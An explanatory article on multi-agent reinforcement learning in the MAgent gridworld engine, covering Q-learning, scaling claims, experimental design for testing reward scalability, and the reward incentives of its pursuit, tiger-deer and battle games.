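# Emergent cooperation, flocking and reward scalability in large multi-agent gridworlds

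## Reinforcement learning with many agents and the MAgent gridworld

A multi-agent gridworld is a simulation in which many software agents share a board of square cells and learn by trial and error how to move, hunt, fight or gather food. Each agent is a simulated individual that observes a patch of the board, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Since 2017 researchers have built such worlds for dozens of agents, hundreds and, by their own account, up to a million. They have reported predators that close a ring around their prey, armies that encircle one another, and groups that move like flocks. The literature calls these patterns emergent because nobody wrote them into the rules or assigned rewards for them. Some are only coordination, meaning that the agents' actions fit together, whatever the motive. Cooperation also requires that the participants end up better off than each would be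 alone.

The practical question behind this work is whether a reward rule that works with a handful of agents will bring about the same outcome with ten thousand. A reward rule is a fixed specification of which events earn how much and for whom, and it has reward scalability if the outcome stays the same as the population grows. Other results are easily mistaken for evidence of reward scalability. An engine can run a million agents even if none of them learns anything. A large population can learn very well but learn something the designer never wanted. And a policy (the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action) may keep working when moved from a group of fifty to a group of five thousand, but that doesn't show what the agents would have learned had they trained among five thousand from the start.

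### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action that changes that state, then receives a new observation and a reward for the action (Farama Foundation, 2022). Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

"More" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted sum

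r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal for group behaviour. Suppose a predator can either snatch a payment of 1 now and lose the prey, or spend ten steps helping to close a trap and then collect 1 on every step for good. The trap is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 that comes to about 12, and at γ = 0.5 to about 0.002. The break-even point lies near γ = 0.835. Below it, even perfect training will not turn these predators into trappers, because snatching really is the better policy by the measure the designer chose.

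Much of the work in this field rests on the Q-function. Q(o, a) is an estimate of the discounted sum an agent will collect if it takes action a after observing o and chooses as well as it can from then on. With good estimates in hand the policy is trivial: take the action with the highest Q. Learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

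Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the current estimate is 2, the reward is 0, the best next value is 4, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the bracket is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 and the estimate rises to 2.16. It rises without a reward because the action led to an observation with a high estimated value. Over many repetitions, these updates carry value backwards from a reward to the actions that made it possible. The agent must also try a random action occasionally, or it would never learn the value of the actions it neglects.

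A table of Q-values does not work in a gridworld, where an agent may never see exactly the same view twice. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the bracketed error, using batches of past steps stored in a replay buffer. In *MAgent*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the gridworld engine central to this literature and supplied three learning algorithms with it: DQN, a variant with memory (DRQN), and A2C, which adjusts the policy directly with the help of a value estimate. DQN performed best in their settings, and they used it for most of what they showed.

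### When everyone else is learning too

The update rule assumes that the same action in the same situation leads to the same results with the same probabilities, however long training lasts. A second learner breaks that assumption. The standard formal model for multiple agents is the Markov game, which *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, traces to Shapley and Littman. It consists of N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ. The transition depends on all the agents' actions together, but each agent controls only its own. The results an agent observes from its action are therefore an average over what the others are doing, and the others keep changing. Such an environment is called non-stationary.

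As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack earns a reward of 1 if a second hunter strikes the same prey in the same step, and every attack carries a penalty of 0.1. Early in training, the hunters act more or less at random, and a second hunter joins an attack 5% of the time. An attack is then worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, so a hunter correctly learns not to attack. If the others later join half the time, the same attack is worth +0.4. The hunter's old estimate is now wrong, but the replay buffer is still full of steps that support it. The usual proof that Q-learning converges to the right values does not cover this case. If every hunter learns not to attack early in training, they may never learn to attack together.

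The simplest response is to ignore the problem and use independent learning, in which each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats all the others as part of the environment. The obvious alternative, learning one value for every combination of the agents' actions, is infeasible with many agents. In Battle, a game that comes with the engine, 162 agents choose among 21 actions each by default, which makes about 10²¹⁴ combinations.

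Parameter sharing is even more efficient. All agents of one type use and train the same neural network. Each agent inputs its own view and receives its own action, so 81 soldiers produce 81 training samples per step, compared with one for a single agent. The network also doesn't need to grow with the population. Zheng and colleagues used parameter sharing in all three of their algorithms.

Agents that share a network do not necessarily share an interest. Under individual reward, an agent's reward depends on what it does or what happens to it, and each training sample contains only the reward of the agent that produced it. The network learns which actions earn reward for a single agent in a given situation, and every agent then acts on what the network has learned. If such agents end up helping each other, helping must on average have increased the helper's own reward, unless training went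 wrong. Under team reward, by contrast, every member receives the same reward, calculated from the whole group's result.

When agents share a network, two agents with identical views will pick the same action, or choose between actions with the same odds, even when one should go left and the other right. To restore some diversity, Zheng and colleagues trained an identity embedding, a short list of learned numbers, for each agent's ID. The network takes this embedding as an extra input, so it can produce different behaviour for different agents.

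In centralised training with independent execution, the training procedure may use the whole board and every agent's actions, while the finished policies use only each agent's own view. Usually a second network, the critic, scores actions using the full information, and those scores train the policies. The critic is needed only during training. This approach partly reduces non-stationarity, because the critic's input includes the other agents' actions. It also gets harder as N grows, because a critic that takes in every agent separately needs a larger input. In 2017 Zheng and colleagues remarked that most leading multi-agent algorithms stopped at dozens of agents.

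In games with opponents, researchers must also choose whom to train against. In self-play, copies of the learning policy control the other side, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner and nobody has to program it. But if both armies improve together, each still wins about half the time, so the win rate doesn't show progress. Researchers therefore tend to evaluate against a fixed opponent. In *SCoUT* (2026), a study of communication among agents, the red team in Battle faces a blue team that uses a pretrained independent DQN policy.

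### Inside the engine

A MAgent world is a square grid in which each cell holds an agent, a wall or nothing. According to the Farama Foundation's *GridWorld* documentation, compiled C++ code holds the state of the world, and the researcher's Python program only sends and fetches arrays. At each time step, Python fetches the observations of a whole group as a single array. The shared network turns them into a list of integers, one action per agent, and Python passes the list back. The engine advances the world by one step, Python collects the rewards, and the engine removes dead agents. Because no slow Python loop has to handle the agents one by one, a large group takes much less time to run than its size would suggest. The maintained version also offers an interface that handles agents one at a time, which the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page demonstrates. This interface is easier to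 read but probably slower with hundreds of agents.

Each agent has a rectangular body. According to the Farama Foundation's *Config* page, the designer sets each agent type's height and width, health, movement range per step, attack damage, healing rate, and circular or sector-shaped field of view. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) states that in Battle, a move succeeds only if the target cell is empty. Agents can therefore block one another; without this, predators could not trap prey by surrounding it.

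Each agent sees a stack of small maps, or channels, centred on itself. In the Farama Foundation's *Battle* settings, this window measures 13 by 13 cells and has five channels: obstacles, teammates' presence, teammates' health, opponents' presence, and opponents' health. Health is given as a fraction of the maximum. The window covers 169 of the 2,025 cells on the default 45 by 45 board, or about 8%, so no agent sees the whole battle.

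In minimap mode, described on the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* page, agents receive their own position and two coarse density maps showing where each team stands on the whole board, in addition to their local view. The mode is off by default in the current environments, but the 2017 engine also offered optional global information. A claim that agents worked out a board-wide strategy from local information therefore holds only if these options were off.

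In most of the current environments, a researcher can also add ten channels that carry the agent's number in binary, enough to tell 1,024 agents apart. This code is fixed, whereas the 2017 team trained an embedding. The channels are also off by default, so agents that share a network in an unmodified game of Battle differ only in what they see.

An agent cannot move and attack in the same step. A soldier in Battle has 21 possible actions. It can do nothing, move to one of 12 nearby cells, or attack one of the 8 cells around it.

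The designer defines rewards in a small description language, stating each event as a subject, a predicate and sometimes an object, for example "any member of group 1", "attack", "any member of group 2". The engine checks on each step whether the event has occurred and, if so, gives the specified rewards to the receivers the designer has named. The predicates cover killing, attacking, colliding, dying, and standing at a point or inside a region. Two others are called "in_a_line" and "align". Judging by their names, they would let a designer reward formations directly, so it helps to check the reward rule before calling a formation emergent. Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", so a designer can require joint action by rewarding "A attacks C and B attacks C" and giving nothing for a lone attack.

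The reward must go to an agent that took part in the event, unless the designer names a fixed agent as the receiver. The language therefore tends towards individual reward. A rule need not mention population size. One that rewards any predator for attacking any prey has the same wording for ten predators as for ten thousand, although how often the event occurs may vary with the number of agents.

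### The claim of one million agents

Zheng and colleagues wrote that MAgent "can host up to one million agents on a single GPU server", which they attributed to network sharing and identity embeddings. The claim is computationally plausible. A Battle-sized view contains 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 numbers, or about 3.4 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so the views of a million agents need about 3.4 gigabytes, and one shared network can process them in batches.

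Zheng and colleagues claimed only that MAgent can "host" a million agents. They did not report the time per step, describe the server, or say what agents learned at that size. The armies in their own Battle demonstration had hundreds of soldiers each. The claim is good evidence that somebody can run a very large simulation, but it is no evidence that a million agents learned well, and still less that a reward rule kept producing the intended outcome among them. They also cited a separate preprint by an overlapping team with "million-agent reinforcement learning" in its title, which has to be judged on its own data.

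### From a conference demonstration to MAgent2

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London built the engine and demonstrated it live at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, where, according to the *MAgent* abstract, visitors could play against the trained agents. The accompanying paper describes three games (pursuit, gathering and battle), all of which survive in some form today.

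Jordan Terry, Benjamin Black and Mario Jayakumar took over the MAgent code in 2020, mainly to supply games for PettingZoo, a library that gives multi-agent environments a standard interface. The *magent* page on the package index piwheels dates the first release of their version to 8 April 2020 and the last under the old name to 31 August 2022. In their description of the fork, a copy of which is hosted by the security company Socket, they promise much cleaner code and "no major differences" from the original.

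The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* show that PettingZoo then removed its MAgent content on 25 October 2022, the day the Foundation announced its existence, and added a pointer to the standalone MAgent2 package that December. The Foundation's *MAgent (moved to MAgent2)* page explains that the environments kept their names and version numbers, so changing one import line is usually enough to update old programs.

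MAgent2 is still maintained, but not very actively. The Farama Foundation's *Projects* page lists it as "Mature", the label for maintained projects that meet the Foundation's standards. According to the *Project Standards* page, these include support for every current version of Python wherever a project's dependencies allow it. In a 2024 copy of the release notes on Safety's *Magent2* page, the newest version was 0.3.3, a minor maintenance release that added ready-built packages for Python 3.11 and dropped Python 3.7. The Foundation's home page for MAgent2 still lists "Python 3.7+" as the requirement. PettingZoo, by comparison, gained support for Python 3.13 and 3.14 in April 2026. Newcomers will probably have some trouble installing MAgent2 on a recent machine.

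The library comes with six environments. Besides Battle, the Foundation documents *Adversarial Pursuit*, *Battlefield*, *Combined Arms*, *Gather* and *Tiger Deer*, with these default populations:

| Environment | Agents by default | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Pursuit | 75 (25 predators, 50 prey) | Large, slow predators try to trap small, fast prey and tag them repeatedly |
| Battle | 162 (81 a side) | Two armies fight on one board |
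| Battlefield | 24 (12 a side) | The same fight with small teams on a larger board with obstacles |
| Combined Arms | 162 (45 melee and 36 ranged a side) | Sturdy short-range fighters and fragile long-range ones make up each army |
| Gather | 495 | Agents compete for a finite supply of food and can kill one another |
| Tiger Deer | 121 (20 tigers, 101 deer) | Tigers earn reward only when two of them attack a deer in the same step |

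These counts are in the hundreds at most, far below the million in the 2017 abstract, although most of the games have more agents on a larger map. Other platforms built for large populations work at a similar scale. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) puts 128 agents in the standard setting of a world modelled on online role-playing games.

Battle has become the usual test bed, and researchers were still publishing on it in 2026, but its settings vary between papers. *Mean-Field Diffuser* gives its agents the 13-by-13 window of the official documentation. *SCoUT*, which uses an earlier version of the environment, lists a view radius of 3, which would make the window seven cells across. Health, healing and damage per hit are the same in both papers. An agent with the smaller window sees less than a third as many cells, and that could easily change which group tactics it can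 learn.

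## What it means for a reward to scale, and how to test it

To test whether a reward rule scales, a researcher fixes the rule and the training procedure, then trains N agents from scratch in a separate world for each of several values of N. In each world, the researcher measures an outcome W(N) that the designer wants for its own sake, such as catch per agent, survival or win rate. The rule scales over a range of N if W(N) stays at or above the designer's target throughout that range. A claim that a rule scales has to include the range, because a rule that works from 10 agents to 1,000 could still fail at 100,000.

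Holding the reward rule fixed means keeping its whole formula the same, including bonuses. Suppose cooperation breaks down at 500 agents and the researcher restores it by doubling the bonus for joint attacks. The experiment has then tested one rule at small N and another at large N, and the first rule didn't scale. Adjustments like this are probably common. In their survey *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) observe that swarm-based methods typically need heavy reward shaping (extra rewards that steer the learning) for each domain.

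The choice of W matters as much. If ten hunters catch 20 deer and a thousand hunters catch 500, the total has risen 25-fold but the catch per head has dropped from 2 to 0.5. That is a success if the goal is to reduce the number of deer, but not if it is to keep the hunters well fed. Win rates can also mislead, because an army that grows while its opponent stays the same size will win more often, whatever its soldiers have learned.

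Average reward can rise while the outcome gets worse, which makes it an unreliable choice for W even though the engine already supplies it. In Battle, a soldier gains 5 for a kill and loses only 0.1 for dying. Counting just kills and deaths, an army of 81 that kills 70 opponents and then dies to the last soldier collects about 342, while an army that kills 41 and loses 10 collects 204. In Softmax's *Magent Battle*, a competition built on a port of the game, the side with more soldiers standing at the end wins, so the first army would have lost and the second would have won. deligentfool's *Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses total reward to determine when the opponent receives an updated copy of the learner's network, but uses kills to determine who has won a test game.

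### Engine speed, successful learning and transfer

Reward scalability is easiest to distinguish from engine speed. Suppose each guard in a gridworld earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends next to a gate, and the designer wants visitors to pass through a guarded gate. This works well with four guards, but ten thousand guards on the same board fill the cells around the gate and block every visitor. The reward has then failed to scale, even if the engine still simulates a thousand steps per second.

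An algorithm can also learn well at large N and still produce the wrong outcome. Suppose slow predators earn 1 each time they tag a prey animal, and the designer wants the prey driven off the board. Three predators can't hold an animal in place, so it runs for the exit after a tag or two. But three hundred predators learn to surround it and tag it on every step, so reward per predator rises smoothly throughout training even though no prey ever leaves the board.

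W(N) may also fall because training failed, even though the incentives were fine. In a team problem called Gaussian Squeeze, for example, each added agent makes it harder for the others to see what their own choices contributed. W(N) therefore measures a reward rule and a learning algorithm together. To tell which is at fault, one can program the wanted behaviour by hand, run it in every agent, and then switch a single agent to the most profitable alternative anyone can find. If that agent now earns more, the incentives are at fault, and a better algorithm would only reach the bad outcome sooner. If no alternative earns more, the wanted behaviour is at least stable once the agents reach it, and the training is the more likely cause.

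Policy transfer is harder to distinguish from reward scalability, because it involves real learned behaviour in a large group. Suppose mending a leak earns a reward of 1, split equally among all N agents, and gives the mender a penalty of 0.05. With ten agents, the mender's share is 0.1, which exceeds the penalty, so the agents learn to mend leaks. A thousand copies of the resulting policy will keep mending leaks, because they are no longer being trained. But if a thousand agents train together from the start, the mender's share is only 0.001, and they learn to leave the leaks alone. The policy therefore transfers successfully to a population size at which the reward rule fails to teach it.

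Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "learning adaptability" for whether a training method still applies when the population, the reward structure or the available information changes, and "policy adaptability" for whether a trained policy can cope with new conditions and how much further training it needs to do so. Reward scalability is a narrower form of learning adaptability in which the population changes but the reward rule stays the same.

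### Map size and density

The ready-made games in MAgent2 make it awkward to vary N alone. Battle has a setting for map size but none for the number of soldiers, and the Farama Foundation notes that a larger map brings more agents. On the default board of 45 by 45 cells, each army has 81 soldiers, exactly 4% of the 2,025 cells. In a script for an earlier version of the game, deligentfool comments that a map size of 40 gives 64 agents. If that means 64 per army, the share is again 4%, this time of 1,600 cells. Each army most likely fills 4% of the board at any size, apart from rounding, though two map sizes aren't enough to prove it.

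The two armies together then have a density of 162 / 2,025 = 0.08 agents per cell. A soldier's window covers 13 × 13 = 169 cells, so if the armies spread out evenly, a soldier has about 169 × 0.08 ≈ 13.5 agents in view, itself included, and fewer near the edge of the board. At the same density, a 450 by 450 board would hold 16,200 soldiers, and each would still have about the same number of agents in view.

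Rewards in Battle are as local as the view, since a soldier earns them for its own hits and kills in neighbouring cells. For a single soldier, the battle with 16,200 agents is therefore much like the battle with 162. If a hundred default boards were laid out in a square with walls between them, the total population would be 16,200, but every soldier would be in the same fight as before, and W per head would be the same for any reward rule. Removing the walls produces the 450-by-450 board. Success there is weak evidence that a rule scales, because a rule that couldn't cope with large numbers might well succeed too.

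Defenders of such experiments can rightly reply that taking down the walls changes the battle. Suppose each army stands in a square block. An army of 81 has 9 soldiers in its front rank, or 11% of the total, while an army of 8,100 has 90, or about 1%. The front grows only with the square root of the army's size, so most of a large army waits behind it. Fighting through all the ranks takes about ten times as long, but a default game still stops after 1,000 steps. Retreating soldiers can block the ones behind them, and the jam can spread across the whole army even though each soldier reacts only to its neighbours. Encircling the whole enemy army also requires a much longer march.

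The discount factor makes these long-range effects harder to learn. deligentfool uses γ = 0.95, which discounts a reward 50 steps away to about 8% of its original value. A soldier moves at most two cells per step, so in 50 steps it can travel 100 cells, which is more than twice the width of the default board but less than a quarter of the width of the large one. On the large board, an event on the far side can therefore decide the battle without noticeably affecting what a soldier learns. This makes success at constant density better evidence when W depends on the shape of the whole battle, as the win rate does, than when W is something like hits per soldier. Researchers could check this directly by running the large board with and without the walls. If W is the same in both, the extra soldiers did not add to the difficulty.

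The walls partly confound even that comparison. A soldier's window extends past the edge from 46% of the cells on a 45-by-45 board, but from only 5% on a 450-by-450 board. Behaviour could therefore change between the two sizes just because a smaller share of soldiers can back against a wall. Starting from a larger board would reduce this problem.

The argument from local views is also weaker when the minimap is on, as it is in deligentfool's script, because the minimap's contents depend on the size of the battle.

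Comparing different games from the library changes even more variables at once. Battlefield has the same reward rule as Battle, but by the Farama Foundation's figures it puts 24 soldiers on an 80 by 80 grid, a density of 0.00375, or about 0.6 agents per window. Going from Battlefield to Battle multiplies N by about 7 and density by about 21, and removes the obstacles. If soldiers cooperated in only one of the games, it would be unclear which of these changes was responsible.

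### Varying numbers and density separately

A sound test needs boards of several sizes for each population. The following design would work for two equal armies. Its first entry at density 0.08, with 128 soldiers on a 40 by 40 board, matches the set-up in deligentfool's script if the 64 in that script is the number of soldiers per army.

| Agents in total | Density 0.02 | Density 0.08 | Density 0.32 |
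|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 80 × 80 | 40 × 40 | 20 × 20 |
| 512 | 160 × 160 | 80 × 80 | 40 × 40 |
| 2,048 | 320 × 320 | 160 × 160 | 80 × 80 |
| Agents in a 13 × 13 window | 3.4 | 13.5 | 54 |

Each column shows the effect of population size at constant density, and each row shows the effect of crowding at constant N. The three 80-by-80 boards cover the case most people probably have in mind, in which more agents are added to the same space. If W drops only along the rows, the rule works less well under crowding. A drop down the columns would be much more interesting, because local conditions stay the same there.

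Every cell of the table also needs a baseline without learning, such as soldiers that act at random, because density alone changes the outcome. If the soldiers stand on randomly chosen grid cells, the chance that a given soldier has at least one opponent within reach is about 8% at density 0.02, 28% at 0.08 and 75% at 0.32. Hits per soldier would therefore rise steeply from left to right even without learning. The result to report is how far the trained agents exceed the baseline. A simple hand-written policy, such as "walk to the nearest opponent and attack", would be a tougher baseline and would show whether the learned coordination improves on a simple rule.

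The researcher should choose W, and the level that counts as success, before looking at any trained agents, because anyone who watches enough recordings of a thousand agents will find some pattern that looks like teamwork and can then pick a measure to match. The researcher should choose the opponent with the same forethought. A fixed opponent that trained in small battles may play badly in large ones, which alone would raise the learner's win rate. A hand-written opponent avoids most of this problem, although it too may suit some board sizes better than others. Softmax also plays every match twice with the sides swapped, because the two armies' starting positions in the original game are not quite symmetrical.

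Retraining the agents at each N requires deciding how much training is fair. In deligentfool's program, an army of 64 produces up to 25,600 training samples in a 400-step game, and the program updates the network about 800 times from them. An army of 6,400 would produce 2.56 million samples and trigger 80,000 updates. The large army therefore gets a hundred times as many updates if both armies play the same number of games, but plays only a hundredth as many games if both get the same number of samples. The replay buffer, at 80,000 samples, would hold about three games of the small army but only 3% of one game of the large army. The learning conditions therefore change with army size even when the algorithm's settings stay the same. It seems best to train until W levels off at each size and to publish the whole learning curve.

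Researchers should repeat every run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the random choices during training. Runs with identical settings can produce very different results, depending on what the agents happen to try early on. If three runs out of five reach a survival rate of 0.9 and the other two get stuck at 0.1, the average is 0.58, which is far from the result of any single run.

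### How rarely researchers do this

Training time is one obstacle. Zheng and colleagues say training on MAgent's example games takes about a day on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Nine boards with five seeds each make 45 runs, or about 45 days on one such card, and the largest populations would take longer. Newer simulators should shorten this. *TABX* (2026) introduces a battle simulator that runs many games in parallel on graphics processors and gives users fine control over the environment's parameters. One of its stated purposes is to study emergent behaviour.

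Habit is probably the bigger obstacle. Geng, Pateria and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, reviewed about 120 papers from 2015 to 2024 and found that most current research in the wider field still uses few agents or short tasks. They also warn against measuring difficulty by the number of agents, because how much the agents depend on one another matters too. Some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale than others with many. A hundred walled-off battles are an extreme example of many agents with very little dependence on one another.

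Papers about scalability usually concern algorithms and tend to say little about the reward rule. Hu and colleagues write that such papers commonly leave unclear whether the reward structure, the timing of the agents' actions, the mix of agent types and the available information stay fixed as the population grows, though they don't count how many papers have this gap. They ask researchers to state what they are evaluating, which assumption changes and when, and how much adaptation they allow. Without those details, a reader who learns that a method "scales to 1,000 agents" can't tell whether the agents trained at that size, or whether they earned rewards for the same things as the first ten.

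## Cooperation from individual rewards in pursuit, hunting and battle

To judge whether agents have learned to work together, one first needs to know what each of them could earn by looking only after itself. Three of the MAgent games have reward rules simple enough to work this out on paper. These are the default rewards in the Farama Foundation's documentation:

| Game | Agent | Gains | Losses |
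|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Pursuit | Predator | 1 for tagging a prey animal | 0.2 for every attempt |
| Adversarial Pursuit | Prey | None | 1 for each tag it suffers |
| Tiger Deer | Tiger | 1 for attacking a deer in the same step as another tiger | None |
| Tiger Deer | Deer | None | 0.1 for each attack it suffers, 1 for dying |
| Battle | Soldier | 0.2 for a hit, 5 for a kill | 0.1 for every attack, 0.1 for dying, 0.005 for every step |

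All of these are individual rewards. No agent earns anything because its group did well.

### Holding prey in Adversarial Pursuit

A predator receives a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a successful tag and −0.2 for a miss. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for an attempt is p − 0.2, so attempting a tag is better than standing still whenever p is above 20%.

Free prey are hard to tag twice, though. According to the Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit* page, predators can step to only 4 neighbouring cells while prey can step to 8, and a predator that stops to tag falls behind. But a tag does no damage, so predators can tag trapped prey on every step until the game ends. With the discount factor of 0.95 that deligentfool uses for Battle, tagging on every step forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.95) = 16, or twenty times as much as a single tag. A predator should give up a certain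 tag now if doing so lets it start tagging trapped prey within 58 steps.

The documented reward for a tag also doesn't shrink when several predators tag the same animal. Four predators around one animal would each earn 0.8 per step, so none has a reason to drive the others away, and each additional predator makes escape harder.

The training results roughly matched this calculation. In the 2017 version of the game, Zheng and colleagues saw predators join nearby teammates to form several types of enclosure around prey. The predators then collected reward on every step.

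How much teamwork the enclosures required is less clear. A predator next to its prey can tag it and also blocks an escape route. If every predator walked to the nearest free cell beside an animal and started tagging, several of them would surround it while ignoring each other.

A predator that gave up a tag to close a gap would be more convincing evidence of cooperation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes something close to this in a small group of pursuers moving in continuous space. The pursuers occasionally backed away from the evader, apparently to keep their formation intact, and they outperformed hand-designed pursuers that couldn't make such small adjustments. But the evidence comes from recordings viewed after training, and an occasional step backwards could also be a mistake.

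Pursuers do not always learn to surround their target. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drones in continuous three-dimensional space rarely did. One drone rushed at the target while two others approached more slowly, ready for a second attempt if the first failed. This is also coordination, and it lowered the risk of collisions. The paper tentatively suggests that the evader was clumsy enough early in training to catch by direct pursuit, and that the drones were slow to replace that habit. The drones were also agile and needed to succeed only once, whereas predators in Adversarial Pursuit are slow and earn more reward the longer they hold an animal. The predators therefore probably learn to enclose their prey in large part because of the movement settings and the harmless tags.

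### Joint strikes in Tiger Deer

In Tiger Deer, a deer starts with 5 health points, loses 1 for each attack and regains 0.1 per turn, according to the Farama Foundation's *Tiger Deer* page. If two tigers attack together, the deer's health drops to 3 and recovers to 3.1. The second joint attack leaves it at 1.1, or 1.2 after recovery, and the third kills it. Each tiger has then earned a reward of 3, assuming that the final attack counts for both.

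Three or four tigers would kill the deer in two strikes, and each would earn only 2. A pair therefore earns the most reward per tiger from each deer, although a larger pack may be better at catching one. This fits the documentation's advice that tigers should form small teams, though that advice reflects what the designers expected rather than what trained tigers did.

Tigers also starve. They start with 10 health points and lose 0.1 per turn, so a tiger that never eats dies after 100 turns. Each deer restores 8 points. Over a full game of 500 turns a tiger loses 50 points, so it must eat five deer to survive. The 20 tigers therefore need 100 of the default board's 101 deer if each deer feeds one tiger, but only 50 if both members of a pair get the full meal. The Farama Foundation's *Config* page describes the food only as health gained for killing, so it is unclear whether one or both tigers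 receive it.

Hunger probably has little influence on what tigers learn, because a tiger that starves loses only its later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 80 turns away is weighted at less than 2% of its full value.

In Tiger Deer, a tiger that attacks alone gets no reward but loses nothing by trying. This makes the game easier than the stag hunt, the standard example of risky cooperation in game theory. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag gives up a hare he could have caught alone, so he has to be fairly confident that his partner will join him. A tiger has no such alternative to give up, so it might as well attack whenever it is beside a deer. The only difficulty is getting a second tiger there while the deer is still in reach.

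In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, Lapan (2024) trained tigers first with ordinary attacks and then under a rule that they could attack only in pairs. He notes that pair attacks make both hunting and training much harder, because tigers obtain the reward much less easily.

Lapan's rule seems to differ from the library's. He says that a single tiger's attack has no effect, whereas the Farama Foundation mentions only that it brings no reward. If lone attacks do wound, a tiger could kill a deer with six in a row, eat, and survive alone; otherwise a lone tiger is certain to starve. In the previous edition of the book, Lapan (2020) also added a reward of 0.1 per step for both tigers and deer, which gave tigers a much stronger reason to eat. Ten steps of staying alive then earn as much as a joint strike, and the 80 turns that a meal provides earn up to 8 before discounting,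 compared with 3 for the strikes that killed the deer.

Tigers receive a direct reward for attacking together, so the joint attack itself is not emergent. Travelling in pairs between hunts or driving deer towards each other would be emergent, because tigers receive no direct reward for either.

### Battle rewards killing, not winning

A hit in Battle gives a net reward of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and a miss gives −0.1. If kills are left out, attacking has a positive expected reward only when more than half of the attacks land.

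Kills change this. A lone attacker needs six hits to kill a soldier, which has 10 health points, loses 2 per hit and heals 0.1 per turn. After the fifth hit, the victim still has 0.4 points left. Lapan gives five consecutive attacks, which leaves out the healing. The attacker earns 6 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.6 in total. Five soldiers striking in the same step need only five hits, because the victim gets no time to heal.

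A soldier does well to trade its life for a kill, because the kill earns a reward of 5 and the penalty for dying is only 0.1, a net gain of 4.9. A dead soldier also loses its future rewards, but discounting reduces their value. At a discount factor of 0.95, two kills 10 and 20 steps from now are worth 5 × (0.95¹⁰ + 0.95²⁰) ≈ 4.8. If a soldier can either kill now and die or retreat and make those two kills later, killing now is slightly better.

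Survival has no value in itself either. Over a long game, the penalty of 0.005 per step, with a discount factor of 0.95, adds up to 0.005 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, which equals the penalty for dying. A soldier that expects to land no more hits should therefore be indifferent between living and dying.

Agents receive no reward for winning a battle. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which compares algorithms in battles of 64 against 64, states that armies try to collect reward in training but are tested on whether they destroy the enemy. The two goals overlap a good deal because kills bring in most of the reward, but they differ when a soldier has to decide whether to stay alive for the sake of its army.

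The documentation does not specify who receives the kill reward of 5 when several soldiers land the last blow together, and this affects whether teaming up increases each soldier's reward. If two soldiers attack a healthy opponent at the same time, it dies on the third step, with both striking. If only one gets the 5, each can expect about 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 over three steps, or 0.93 per step. A lone attacker also averages 0.93 per step (5.6 over six steps), so teaming up brings no extra reward. It is still safer, because the victim can strike back at most three times, which isn't enough to kill anyone, while a lone attacker could take six blows and die. If both soldiers get the 5, each earns 5.3 in three steps, nearly twice the lone attacker's reward per step.

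If only the soldier that lands the killing blow gets credit, soldiers would also have an incentive to leave the earlier attacks to others. A soldier that arrived only to finish off a wounded opponent would earn 5.1 in a single step. In a recording, this would be hard to distinguish from a soldier coming to help its comrades. Researchers should therefore check how the engine's source code assigns credit for kills before interpreting massed attacks in Battle as cooperation.

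### Conflicting descriptions of the attack penalty

Published accounts also disagree about the penalty for attacking. According to the Farama Foundation's *Battle* page and *Mean-Field Diffuser*, an agent loses 0.1 for attacking anything. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a widely used reference for this game, applies that penalty only to attacks on an empty cell, and also deducts 0.1 when a soldier is attacked and 0.1 when it is killed. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the same list. Both papers call their list the default, so either one of the descriptions is wrong or the default changed at some point. The Foundation's *Config* page may explain part of the confusion, because it applies the penalty to "performing an attack" but says the purpose is to discourage attacks on empty cells.

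The two versions create different incentives. If the 0.1 penalty applies only to misses, a hit earns the full 0.2 and attacking becomes worthwhile at a hit rate of one in three instead of one in two. The penalty for being attacked probably matters more. A soldier hit by three opponents would lose 0.3 per step and could regain at most 0.2 with an ordinary hit, so it would have an immediate reason to avoid being outnumbered. Under the documented rule, a soldier receives no penalty for being hit until it dies. Soldiers might therefore learn to stay in a closed line, or to strike and withdraw, under one version and not the other.

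Zheng and colleagues reported encirclement and guerrilla warfare in Battle after simple self-play. Encirclement, at least, could arise without a plan. A soldier behind the front rank can't reach an opponent, so to land its own hits it has to walk around the fighting to a free cell beside an enemy. When enough soldiers do this, the army encircles its opponent.

Agents are not guaranteed to learn even the basics. When Lapan trained one army with DQN against opponents that acted at random, the army learned a decent policy within two hours, but training diverged towards the end. This is only one example from a textbook, and it is weak evidence about better-tuned algorithms.

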